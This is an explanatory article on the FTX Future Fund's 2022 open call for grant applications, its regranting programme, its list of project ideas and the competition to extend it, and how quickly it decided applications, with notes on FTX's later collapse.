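# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 Open Call and List of Project Ideas

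## The Future Fund and its call for applications

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It operated from February to November 2022. On its launch day, 28 February, it published a list of projects it wanted someone to start and gave anyone three weeks to apply for funding. It received over 1,700 applications and aimed to decide most of them within 14 days. It funded 69, of which 15 were for work on artificial intelligence (AI).

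### Money and people

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. In February 2021 FTX created a charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, and pledged it 1% of net fee revenue, according to The Block's *Crypto exchange FTX to donate 1% of fee revenue to charities* (2021). Bankman-Fried expected about $400 million in fees that year, so the pledge was worth about $4 million.

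A year later, the foundation launched the much larger Future Fund. Its team planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold et al., 2022) named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main funder, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or Alameda.

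Four people ran the fund at launch. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, was a philosopher who had overseen much of the grantmaking on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, an older and larger funder, before joining the FTX Foundation in November 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted about the fund as "leopold". The economics blog Marginal Revolution, which reposted the launch announcement in *Announcing the Future Fund*, called him "a driving force" behind it. The other two were Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by the summer. The staff was small for a nine-figure budget, and Beckstead (2022) explained in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that the fund relied on outside grant recommenders, more than a dozen external advisers, and a lot of help from Open Philanthropy's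 staff.

In a May 2022 comment on Beckstead's post, Peter Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could harm effective altruism. Nobody from the fund answered. Bankman-Fried had already been taking billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits since 2019, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. FTX's bankruptcy team later listed charitable donations among the uses of the misappropriated money, as Finance Magnates reported in *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*.

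### The ideas behind the fund

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The fund's staff and many of its grantees came from the movement. Bankman-Fried also took his life plan from it. At 20, he set out to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, explains most of what the fund chose to support. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so longtermists think even a small cut in the chance of extinction, or of a collapse with no recovery, could outweigh large benefits to people today. They call such dangers existential risks, and usually rank engineered pandemics and advanced AI near the top. They fear that very capable AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended. AI alignment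 research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

The fund's areas of interest included AI, catastrophic biological risk, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself. One reader thought economic growth was an odd choice, since the movement had generally preferred to work on specific risks. Beckstead replied that the fund had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology, that growth still looked good from a longtermist point of view, and that the staff disagreed about the order of priority. Another reader asked why the mission left out animals. Beckstead said that animals counted morally, but that the fund could benefit both humans and animals mainly by influencing the human trajectory. The fund would therefore support animal welfare work only if it saw a good case that the work was among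 the best ways to improve the long-term future.

### Four ways to give money away

The staff's primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A funding model here is a routine for finding projects and getting money to them. It is scalable if it keeps working as the budget grows, without a proportional increase in the funder's own hours. Beckstead and colleagues wanted the tests to be bold so that a clear failure would give them good reason to try something entirely different. They said in advance that if the decentralised approaches failed, they would probably lean towards having the funder itself get projects started.

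They planned to test four approaches:

- The open call was the public invitation to apply. The fund described what it wanted, offered a quick form, and waited to see who came.
- In regranting, the fund gave outside individuals, known as regrantors, budgets from which to recommend grants.
- Prizes would reward finished work that the fund wanted to see. The staff still had only early drafts in July, and later launched one for arguments about AI, the Worldview Prize.
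- The fourth approach was to recruit founders directly for projects on the list, through workshops, headhunting or incubation in-house. The staff thought at launch that this might become their main focus for the year.

The regranting programme opened on the same day as the open call. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) describes a first cohort of 21 regrantors, with budgets typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas and deal with the grantees themselves. The fund then screened each recommendation, chiefly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually replied within 72 hours. It paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. In April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors and added "grant recommenders", who had no budgets but to whose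 suggestions the fund gave some deference.

The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, so people without connections could not look up a regrantor and ask for money. Readers of the fund's progress report mostly defended the secrecy, saying that a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests and invite people to game the system. One reader, Gavin, pointed out that the open call had previously offset the secrecy.

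Staff-led grants were a further stream, and the fund did not regard them as an experiment. These were grants that its own staff found and made outside the open call and regranting. They nonetheless carried most of the money, according to the totals that Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, published on 1 July:

| Stream | Who found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
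|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | The applicants came forward | 69 | about $27 million | about $390,000 |
| Regranting | Outside regrantors | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Staff-led | The fund's own staff | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |

The open call accounted for about a fifth of the $132 million the fund had committed by then. More than half of the total went through the most conventional channel, in large grants such as $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups.

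### How it differed from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy ("Open Phil", since renamed Coefficient Giving) already funded many of the same causes. It listed its longtermist focus areas as biosecurity, AI risk and building the longtermist effective altruism community, all of which fell within the Future Fund's areas of interest. In a comment on the launch post, a reader named Keith Wynroe said he had the impression that Open Philanthropy had more money for these areas than projects to spend it on, and asked what a second rich funder would add if that was true.

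Beckstead called the fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and said their background worldviews were very similar. But he presented the open call with its published project ideas, the regranting programme, and probably prizes as new methods, which he hoped would launch projects "that wouldn't have happened otherwise". He also agreed with another commenter, Jonas Vollmer, that more grantmaking capacity would help in itself.

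Another reader had suggested that the Future Fund stood out because it proposed projects and wanted very large ones, whereas Open Philanthropy mostly backed existing organisations. Vollmer disagreed and thought Open Philanthropy did both as well. The two funders differed more clearly in staffing. Open Philanthropy employed programme officers, specialists who get to know one field and look for grants in it, and Beckstead had been one. The Future Fund had no dedicated programme officers in any of its areas. Beckstead and colleagues said this was partly deliberate, because they did not know how many good ideas each area held and wanted to find out before specialising.

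Beckstead's answer implies that the open call was very important. Two funders with nearly the same worldview will tend to like the same proposals, so if money was not the main constraint, a second funder is useful largely because it brings in projects that the first would never have seen.

### The terms of the call

Almost anyone could apply to the fund, including nonprofits and companies. Beckstead confirmed in replies to readers that individual professionals could apply directly and that academic research was eligible. Someone with several projects could send several applications. If a company planned to do something profitable with the money, the fund wanted equity in return. The fund claimed no intellectual property rights over what grantees produced, and it did not publish applications.

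The fund set no upper limit on requests, but it did set a minimum. Steen Hoyer, an applicant, quoted its application page as saying that the fund would not accept requests for less than $100,000, "in order to distribute labor and keep ourselves focused". This largely excluded students who wanted a few thousand dollars for a summer of AI safety research. The fund made most of its small grants through regrantors, and 110 of the 168 regrants were under $50,000. But it cannot have applied the minimum very strictly to awards, since Beckstead and colleagues also counted six grants under $50,000 in the open call.

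Universities usually keep part of each research grant to cover buildings and administration. The fund capped these indirect costs at 10% of a project's direct costs, copying Open Philanthropy's policy. Charles He, a commenter, was 80% confident in his explanation of why such a cap would apply only to universities. He said that their standard rates run from 25% to 40% or higher, and that they tend to waive them only when a funder publicly declares a lower rate for all applicants.

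An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in June that the university would gladly accept the cap but could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status, and without proof could submit proposals only at its full federal rate. The University of California, Santa Cruz, asked twice for evidence that the foundation legally existed. Part of the difficulty was that the fund had several ways to pay. Beckstead told one applicant that the money might come from FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes), or from another source if the fund was making an investment.

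Applicants filled in a Google form, with questions that included the most impressive thing they had ever done and how much money a year their project could productively use "at maximum scale down the road". The second question reflected the fund's particular wish for massively scalable projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Founders of new organisations also had to link to a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme. On the same web page, people could recommend a grant, suggest a prize or express interest in working with the fund.

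### Publicity

Beckstead and colleagues called their publicity plan a "Twitter blitz". They also posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and answered questions in the comments. Marginal Revolution, whose readership extends well beyond the movement, reprinted much of the announcement with the word "Recommended". Blockworks, a cryptocurrency trade publication, covered the launch in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

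News of the call spread unevenly, despite the 1,700 applications. Minh Nguyen, who had links to both effective altruism and the cryptocurrency world and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, wrote that he heard of the fund only in mid-April, through a chance retweet. The call had closed more than three weeks earlier.

### Timeline

- **February 2021:** FTX creates the FTX Foundation.
- **November 2021:** Beckstead joins the foundation as chief executive.
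- **28 February 2022:** The Future Fund launches publicly and opens both the call for applications and the regranting programme.
- **21 March 2022:** The open call closes at midnight Pacific time.
- **Early April 2022:** Regranting expands from its pilot to more than 100 regrantors.
- **1 July 2022:** The fund publishes its first progress report and says it does not plan another open call in the next few months.
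- **10 November 2022:** As FTX collapses, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resign together, warning that the fund will probably be unable to honour many of the grants it has promised.

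## The list of project ideas and the competition to extend it

The project ideas list was a page on the Future Fund's website that later went offline. Applicants to the open call could offer to build something on the list or propose their own idea. The list held at least 29 ideas, which the fund sorted under ten areas of interest: artificial intelligence; biorisk and recovery from catastrophes; epistemic institutions; values and reflective processes; economic growth; great power relations; space governance; effective altruism; empowering exceptional people; and "research that can help us improve". The staff wrote the original list, and in the week after the launch they ran a competition for outsiders to extend it.

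### The original list

The Future Fund (2022) invited outsiders to write entries and gave them one of its own as a model. This entry, "Early detection center", came under biorisk and was less than 100 words long. It began with the problem that people discover new pathogens only after they have spread widely, as with Covid-19, and noted that earlier detection would leave more time to respond. It then identified a gap in existing work, which is that current systems look almost exclusively for known pathogens. The last sentence described the system the fund wanted, which would collect samples from wastewater or travellers, for example, and run a full metagenomic scan on them. Such a scan sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect previously unknown pathogens.

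The staff left everything else to the applicant, including the budget, the number of sites, and how to tell a dangerous sequence from the harmless ones in a city's sewage. Many entries were similar in form, but some were shorter. On voting reform, for example, the fund wrote only that it was excited about civic advocacy for alternative voting methods such as approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like.

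### Ideas about AI

Under "AI alignment prizes", the fund wanted someone to run contests that paid for solutions to specific problems in alignment research. Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, looked into such contests in autumn 2022 and quoted three problems that the fund considered worth a prize:

- Reverse engineer 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers inside such a network, so an entrant would have to work out what all its parts compute.
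- Solve the problem in "Redwood Research's current project". Redwood, an alignment nonprofit, was trying to train a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, as practice for making AI systems avoid a given kind of failure almost perfectly.
- Make an image classifier nearly immune to adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it, without lowering its average performance.

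The second and third problems suit a contest because a judge can measure failures. The first is harder to judge, since experts may disagree about whether they fully understand a network. A researcher at Rethink Priorities found that successful prizes, such as those Britain offered in the eighteenth century for finding longitude at sea, had often rewarded engineering feats with a clear "victory state". Alignment researchers did not agree on which questions mattered most, and outsiders would have little reason to enter if winning depended on the opinions of five specialists.

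A measurable target can still be a poor one. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. It includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, so a different model with the same faults could score much better without being more truthful. An entrant could also train a model on the answers.

The researcher, who spent about 16 hours on the whole investigation, also made a very rough estimate of how much work a huge AI alignment prize would attract. People had put about 3.1 million hours into AI safety since 2000. The Millennium Prizes, seven $1 million awards for famous mathematical problems, had attracted perhaps 7 million hours over about two decades. An alignment prize that attracted one-fortieth as many hours would add 175,000, or roughly 5% of all the AI safety work done so far. That work would cost about $5,700 an hour if the prize were $1 billion, or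 about $570 an hour if a $100 million prize attracted the same number of hours.

The researcher later doubted the comparison, because the Millennium problems carry great prestige among mathematicians and alignment had nothing similar. Rethink Priorities mildly favoured a big prize, but only if it was run especially well. One worry was that newcomers chasing the money would make AI more capable instead of safer. Another was that large salaries might be a better use of the money, since they secure nearly full-time work.

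The fund also listed AI-based cognitive aids, which are AI tools that help people think. In a competition entry on cognitive enhancement, Jan Brauner reasoned that since the fund supported these tools, it should also like drugs and devices with the same purpose. Brauner argued that better thinking would help with innovation and with reflection on values, but thought AI was probably the more promising route at the time.

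### Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes

The fund also wanted a team that could produce a vaccine once the early detection center raised the alarm about a new pathogen. The team would have leading vaccine developers, large factories on standby, and everything ready for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. For any new pathogen, it would develop and test a vaccine and make hundreds of millions of doses within weeks or months. More broadly, the fund was interested in anything that would greatly expand the world's capacity to deploy medical countermeasures.

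Another entry, "Strengthening the Bioweapons Convention", concerned the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check that countries comply. This entry was about preventing deliberate outbreaks, whereas the other biological ideas were mostly about dealing with an outbreak.

Several ideas were for helping people survive and recover from a catastrophe if prevention failed. The fund wanted survivors of a nuclear war or a worst-case pandemic to have the tools, skills and knowledge to rebuild industry. It particularly wanted "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to recreate key technologies using only what survivors would have. It also wanted someone to demonstrate that food production could expand rapidly in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

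"Keeping coal in the ground" had a similar purpose. The fund wanted a project that would make it easy for governments and philanthropists to buy and retire coal mines. Climate change is the usual reason to do this, but the fund pointed out that a collapsed civilisation could find it much harder to industrialise again if fossil fuels were scarce. One forum commenter was considering starting such a project and wondered about building shelters against biological weapons next to the mines.

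### Epistemic institutions

Epistemic institutions are the organisations and practices that help a society work out what is true. The fund had many ideas for them, and several relied on forecasting.

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The fund wanted new platforms that could win regulatory approval, attract many users, and ideally offer questions about the future of AI.

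The fund wanted a **superforecasting institute** that would make forecasting a career for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. It thought few jobs mattered more, but said this one was hard to do full-time. It also worried about forecasters answering questions nobody needed answered, so it was keenest on projects with a plan for choosing questions that mattered to government officials or large funders.

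**Forecasting Our World in Data.** Our World in Data is a website of charts on long-run global trends. The fund wanted superforecasters to extend a hundred of the site's most important charts by one, three, ten, thirty and one hundred years, with a probability distribution for each date.

**Policy evaluation.** The fund credited this idea to a comment by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each year, a survey would ask people whether policy decisions made ten, twenty or thirty years earlier were mistakes, and whether the government did too much or too little. Someone would then subsidise prediction markets on the results of future surveys. A critic of a new policy could cite a market forecast that people would regret it in 20 years. The fund suggested running the survey a few times first, then opening a market on the following year's results before extending the horizon. These markets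 would forecast opinion, so they would help only if people judge policies more accurately in hindsight.

**Expert polling for everything** would set up standing panels of leading economists, philosophers, computer scientists, physicists, biologists and historians to answer important questions in their fields. The fund modeled the idea on the IGM panel of economists and a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It hoped that serious arguments would no longer depend on whether experts really believed something, and that customers might pay for the data.

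**Cost-benefit analysis for everything.** An organisation would assess every programme that took more than 1% of the federal budget, then campaign to expand some and shrink others until an extra dollar did as much good in one programme as in another.

**Books and news.** The fund wanted a publishing house with its own researchers and fact-checkers that would give books away or sell them for almost nothing, aiming for influence rather than profit. It also wanted a news publication that would state its claims as probabilities where possible, separate facts from inferences and discuss the weak points in its analysis. In another entry it asked for newspapers and magazines about humanity's long-term future, or sections on the subject in existing outlets.

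The fund was also interested in a new university because it found academia too incremental, bureaucratic and preoccupied with status. For example, it doubted that existing institutions would do a great job of judging whether this is the "most important century". Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had popularized that idea, arguing that advanced AI could make this century decisive for the whole future.

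### Other areas

Many of the remaining ideas were about finding talented people and freeing up their time. The fund imagined a worldwide search for gifted teenagers, especially those born poor in low-income countries. They would receive full scholarships to accelerated programmes and might be advancing their fields by 17. The fund also wanted fellowships that let professors and executives take a break from their ordinary careers, new schools with more one-on-one tutoring, and campaigns for more high-skilled immigration to the United States.

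For effective altruism itself, the fund wanted more diversity, more blogs and video channels, and firms to handle legal, payroll and visa work for new projects. It also wanted rivals to established organisations, including the career advice group 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell, hoping that competition would be healthy.

The list also included a fund for films about the Future Fund's priority areas, new political jurisdictions that would experiment with government, and a mock constitutional convention. The convention's delegates would work out how to structure international institutions for the long term or how to govern settlements in space.

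### A wish list

The staff had chosen these ideas but had not promised to fund them. A request for proposals normally specifies the work wanted, the money available and how the funder will choose a winner, but the entries on the Future Fund's list had no budgets or selection criteria of their own. Applicants could also ignore the list, since Beckstead and colleagues called it "not exhaustive" and invited other ideas within the areas of interest.

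Most of the entries were for organisations or campaigns, and the projects involving coal mines, films and vaccine factories did not depend on one another. The list was therefore not a research agenda, in which researchers set out a field's open questions and explain how answering them would solve a larger problem.

In a comment on Beckstead's *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022), weeatquince, who ran a team researching charity ideas at Charity Entrepreneurship, asked how carefully the staff had chosen the ideas on the list. Were they likely to be among the top 100 longtermist ideas, or just the top 10,000? The answer would help a founder decide how closely to stick to the list.

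The commenter's own guess, based on the subjects weeatquince knew best, was the top 2,500, meaning that one person could write down about 2,500 ideas that were not obviously better or worse. Voting, for example, is the most visible part of policymaking, but weeatquince thought it was only about 1% of the process, so voting reform would be one of perhaps 100 comparable ways to improve policymaking.

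Another commenter, Linch, doubted that anyone should read the list as a ranking. The best ideas probably resemble one another, so a strict ranking might start with ten nearly identical proposals for AI alignment. People who write a list like this usually want variety, so the list is a good way to show newcomers the range of projects a fund will consider but a poor guide to which would do the most good.

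The fund dropped at least one idea after someone argued against it. In *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, Beckstead thanked the writer of a forum post and added, "Future Fund has removed this project from our projects page in response." He did not name the project or the objection in his reply, which is apparently from autumn 2022.

### The competition

The Future Fund gave people one week, until 7 March 2022, to suggest additions to the list. It offered $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to put on the website, or more in exceptional cases, and promised to credit the author. Entrants could post their ideas publicly as comments on the Effective Altruism Forum or send them privately through a form. An idea might earn only part of the prize if it refined one already on the list, if several people suggested it, or if it needed more work. The staff also wanted to experiment with prizes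 as a way of prompting new ideas.

The Future Fund received close to 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as it expected. The announcement drew more than double the comments of any other post in the forum's history.

Many entries were ambitious. One entrant wanted to buy a leading academic journal and change what it rewarded. Another wanted to pay Fields Medallists and other exceptional people sports-star salaries to spend a year on AI alignment, whether or not they got results. A third proposed offering about 30 books on effective altruism and related subjects to 10,000 libraries. At about $20 a copy, stocking every library with every book would cost about $6 million. The entrant valued each new contributor to the movement at $200,000, so recruiting 30 people would cover the cost. Some readers asked how many people still used libraries.

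Beckstead announced six winning ideas on 24 March. He also announced 15 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, a category the fund added because the response was so large. Fin Moorhouse received $5,000 for a separate list of projects, which the fund thought impressive but too specific to effective altruists to put on its website. If every winner got the full prize, the fund paid out $50,000 in total.

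The open call had closed three days earlier. Applicants could have read the public entries in the forum comments, but they could not have known which ones the fund would choose. The competition may have informed the fund's own thinking, but its results came too late for applicants to use them to learn what else the fund wanted.

### The winning ideas about AI

Three of the six winners were about AI, and two of those were so similar that Beckstead expected to list only one or combine them.

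Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation that would supply training data for any promising alignment research proposal. The data needed for machine learning experiments is often difficult and expensive to collect. Carauleanu thought a reliable supply might draw more machine learning researchers into alignment, and hoped the datasets would do for the field what ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, did for computer vision.

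Elizabeth Barnes had a more specific plan for a company that would supply high-quality human data, meaning people's judgements about complex tasks. Most proposals for aligning advanced AI need such judgements. People might decide whether a critique of an argument is good, break a hard question into easier ones, or examine the output of interpretability tools, which are used to study what happens inside a model. Existing data companies did not fully meet these needs, so some alignment teams managed their own contractors. Barnes wanted a company that would put quality ahead of cost, follow complicated instructions and return results quickly enough for researchers to keep adjusting their experiments.

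Barnes gave two further reasons to start such a company. It would gain experience that might matter at "crunch time", when a laboratory could suddenly need people to check a large volume of output very reliably. It could also influence AI development more generally. A laboratory can improve a product by using more computing power or by training it on better human judgements. Barnes argued that if these judgements became easier to collect, laboratories would have more reason to improve their products by making them better aligned.

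Mark Xu's winning idea was for detailed stories about how the present might turn into the future. The writers would make them as specific and realistic as possible, keep technological development "on trend", and show several plausible technologies existing together in a global economy. Predictions about AI often cover one technology and assume the rest of the world stays the same. Xu hoped that good stories would help people feel, as well as understand in the abstract, that this might be the most important century. His short entry did not discuss the risk that a vivid story can make one possible future seem more likely than it is.

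### AI among the honourable mentions

Toby Shevlane suggested tools for structured access to powerful AI systems. A company that publishes a model loses control over how people use it, but if it keeps the model private, outsiders can't study it. With structured access, people can use and examine a model only within limits that prevent misuse and leaks. OpenAI already gave people access to GPT-3 through an online service without releasing the model. Shevlane thought developers could give outside researchers much more freedom without greatly increasing the danger. He proposed a fellowship for engineers to build open-source tools for this.

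Rumtin Sepasspour wanted a whistleblowing mechanism for existential risks. An employee might see a company building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) without safety measures, or a government official might see leaders greatly increasing another such risk. If they objected internally, they could lose their careers or money. Sepasspour suggested offering them compensation, legal protection and a clear way to get their information acted on. In authoritarian countries, where insiders have little hope of changing policy, the payments could be very large relative to salaries.

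The user Zdgroff proposed advocacy for digital minds, arguing that sentient software is likely to be widespread in the futures that matter most. Advocates might lobby companies to accept responsibilities towards such software in their charters, or campaign for constitutions that grant personhood on the basis of sentience. Zdgroff thought advocates would first need thorough research into which policies would help and how to recognise digital suffering. The Sentience Institute, which was already studying the subject, welcomed the idea in the comments and offered to help coordinate more research.

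### The other awards

Mackenzie Arnold's winning idea filled a gap in the fund's plan for rapid vaccines. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration judge treatments by fixed criteria, which could be far too cautious in a catastrophe. Arnold wanted people to design alternative rules for such emergencies and argue for them. The other two winners were a translation service for writing on effective altruism and a virtual institute for independent researchers.

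MaxG, who received an honourable mention, adapted the early detection center idea for remote places. One or two people with portable sequencing equipment would test wastewater or air from ventilation systems and send in only the data, so no one would need to staff a full laboratory. Another entrant, Pablo, wanted someone to evaluate old grants, including the Future Fund's own, to see which had worked.

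Rory Fenton suggested a worldwide campaign against lead poisoning, on the scale of $100 million a year. A reader pointed out that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project already did this work. The project's Clare Donaldson replied that the team would be excited by a campaign of that size but had only three full-time staff.

### What the fund learned

Beckstead wrote that no idea seemed exceptional enough to deserve more than $5,000. Somewhat to their surprise, the staff already knew most of the ideas they liked, and the entries helped mainly by reminding them of a forgotten project or explaining one clearly.

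The competition brought the fund little that was new, which is less surprising given that much of it took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers shared many of the staff's worries and had often read the same things. Judges may also find it easier to like an idea they have already thought about. The result is fairly good evidence that a one-week contest on this forum would not bring the fund many new ideas, but weaker evidence that nobody elsewhere had any.

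Beckstead also said that the staff found a specific approach to a problem much more useful than a suggestion that somebody should research it. They wanted entrants to explain why the market had not already provided what they were proposing, and complained that many people had proposed "X for EAs", an ordinary service for effective altruists that a business could sell. They were also keen on practical projects that did more than promote effective altruism or longtermism.

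They did not entirely follow this advice in their own choices. The translation service would promote effective altruism, and the virtual institute would provide services to its researchers. They also gave an honourable mention to Ryan Carey's proposal for effective altruist offices in up to 100 towns and cities.

The competition took a lot of work, and the fund was happy to have tried it but undecided about how often to repeat the method. Peter Slattery, one of the less satisfied entrants, thought there had been at least 20 good ideas, and wanted even very short feedback so that people who had given up their free time would know why they lost. Slattery also warned the fund not to assume that people would pursue their ideas without encouragement or a promise of money. Simon Skade similarly said that the fund now had good ideas and needed people to carry them out.

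### Votes and prizes

The competition drew hundreds of entries. Forum users vote on comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Greg Colbourn compared karma scores with the fund's choices and found little correlation. Three of the six winners had posted publicly. They averaged 20 karma, and none was among the 75 highest-scoring entries. The 21 most popular public entries averaged 52. The honourable mentions matched the votes more closely. Nine were public, and eight of those were in the top 75.

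Nathan Young had already explained on the competition page why the votes meant little. Most people probably did not read to the bottom, so entries near the top collected still more votes. For example, the oldest entry there was at one point also the most popular. Commenters suggested hiding the scores and shuffling the order, or showing people two entries at a time and asking which was better. Colbourn added that votes might depend on how well known the author was, and that the private entries might have been stronger.

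The voters and the staff disagreed, but that doesn't show who was right, because the fund's choices were also a matter of taste. Still, a funder that read only the popular entries would have missed all three public winners. A commenter on a later Future Fund contest, in a thread preserved among Beckstead's replies, described the same pattern in a set of Open Philanthropy prizes. The commenter said that half the winners had attracted almost no votes or discussion, and that judges could easily have overlooked them if Open Philanthropy had not committed to reading everything.

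### The argument over translation

The most detailed criticism of a winning idea came from Jan Kulveit, who had earlier written about how to start effective altruism groups in new countries. Kulveit thought the translation service and Carey's offices could both be done well, but could also be useless or harmful. In Kulveit's view, effective altruism spreads from person to person as a tradition of knowledge. A translated book does not create what it needs, which is a highly competent local group who can work out what effective altruism's central question means in their own culture.

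His example was Japan, where the Japanese edition of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, had an Amazon ranking not drastically worse than the English edition's in Britain. Yet effective altruists in Japan had produced little content and few projects.

Kulveit thought funders often made the mistake of seeing that successful groups do something, such as renting an office or publishing in the local language, and starting a central project to make it happen everywhere. But the activity may be a result of having a good group. Kulveit also thought the risk of harm grew the further the people in charge were from a place, culturally and geographically, and the fewer contacts they had there. He thought it would be better to give money to groups that already worked well and let them commission their own translations or find their own offices.

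This was awkward for a fund that wanted massively scalable projects. A fund can pay for translators and rent in 100 cities fairly quickly, but if Kulveit was right, competent local organisers were scarce.

Carey agreed that each office needed capable people to set its culture, but said the number of places with such people was growing rapidly. Carey also said central management would save organisers time and make travel between offices easier for members. Sebastian Schwiecker, who had set up an office for effective altruists in Berlin, doubted there was enough demand. That office covered only 200 square metres and was not full, and Schwiecker guessed that fewer than ten cities worldwide could use a bigger one.

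## The aim of deciding within 14 days

On its website, the Future Fund wrote: "We aim to arrive at decisions on most proposals within 14 days." It added in brackets that more complex cases might need more time. Beckstead quoted the passage in May 2022, after a commenter complained that the fund had missed its deadline. It went on to describe four situations:

- If a request was for less than $1 million, and the staff understood it, liked it and saw no potential for major downsides, it would "probably get approved within a week".
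- If the staff saw no easy path to a strong fit, the applicant would get a quick refusal.
- If they lacked a little information, they would arrange a call.
- Larger grants, and grants that affected whole communities, would need more attention and a process of their own.

The fund also said that it tried to avoid leaving people unsure for months about when they would get an answer.

This was a fairly modest commitment. The fund could have left almost half of the applications undecided after 14 days and still met its aim. The one-week approval was a prediction about proposals that the staff already liked, so applicants couldn't know in advance whether it covered them. The aim also didn't include a date for paying grantees.

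Many applicants nonetheless planned around the 14 days, but they counted from different dates. One person who applied on 19 March wrote on 2 April that time was up, after two weeks of anxious waiting. Another counted from 21 March, when the call closed. The passage did not specify which start date was right, and the two were three weeks apart for someone who had applied on launch day.

Someone also misunderstood how quickly the fund planned to give out money, writing that it would probably hand out $100 million over the two weeks after the call closed. Beckstead replied that $100 million was its target for the whole year and that the fund was not trying to reach it in the first call.

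### The application form

The fund had promised at launch to ask for "the information that is needed and no more". Applicants filled in the *Application for Funding*, a Google form that the fund had set up in FTX's account. The form has since closed, and most of what is known about its questions comes from people who asked about them under the launch post.

Applicants described their project in about 100 words and named the area of interest it belonged to. They could also upload a budget or other documents. Two questions had length limits. Beckstead said the fund had set no others but asked people to keep their answers brief.

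The request for a one-minute video originally applied to anyone "launching a new organization". Someone asked what counted as new, and within an hour Beckstead had changed the wording to say "especially one less than 12 months old". He let applicants decide borderline cases themselves.

The question about how much money a project could use each year "at maximum scale" confused at least one applicant, who asked whether it meant revenue, grant money or the dollar value of the project's social impact. Nobody replied, but the fund probably meant spending, as in its definition of massively scalable projects. Another applicant asked whether "the most impressive thing you've done" had to be part of the proposed project. Beckstead said it could come from any point in the applicant's career.

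### How long decisions took

Some applicants heard back in about 14 days. One who had asked for €400,000 on 15 March learned on 30 March that the fund had turned the project down. But on 5 April, 15 days after the call closed, others were still waiting, and one asked the fund to email everyone a status update.

Beckstead and colleagues reported in July that they had decided a large majority of applications within roughly two weeks and had sent an update to nearly everyone else. About 12% of applications, or roughly 200, took longer, some considerably longer. On 21 April, a month after the call closed, Beckstead wrote that the staff were finishing about 30 of the more complicated ones. By 10 May, about 99% of applicants had a decision, which left fewer than 20 without one. In some of those cases, the fund was waiting for the applicant. When it published its July report, it was still waiting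 for details on two applications that it was excited about.

The applications that took longer to decide were more complex, asked for larger sums, came in close to the deadline, or were in fields that the staff knew less well. The fund had warned applicants that complex or large requests might take longer, but had not told them that applying in the last few days might also mean a longer wait. Its lack of programme officers may have slowed decisions in unfamiliar fields.

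The fund therefore met its aim, if "roughly two weeks" counts as 14 days. But many of the roughly 88% of applications it decided on time were easy to reject, because a large majority of all applications were not very focused on the fund's goals. The staff could also approve some of the most obviously strong applications very quickly, and spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

The overall figure is thus a poor guide to how long the fund took to decide on a serious but debatable proposal. The fund made only 69 awards, and about 200 decisions were late, so the figure could have been the same even if every successful applicant had waited more than two weeks. Beckstead and colleagues did not report how many of the 69 were approved within a week.

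### Lost emails and university paperwork

Some people had trouble submitting the form. One institution's security settings blocked it because it allowed file uploads. Beckstead had not known about the problem and suggested using a different Google account or sending links to documents. On the last day, at least two applicants got an error message that their response was too large, although they believed they were well under the limit. One of them attached the whole application as a Word document, left nearly every box blank, and asked the fund not to throw it away.

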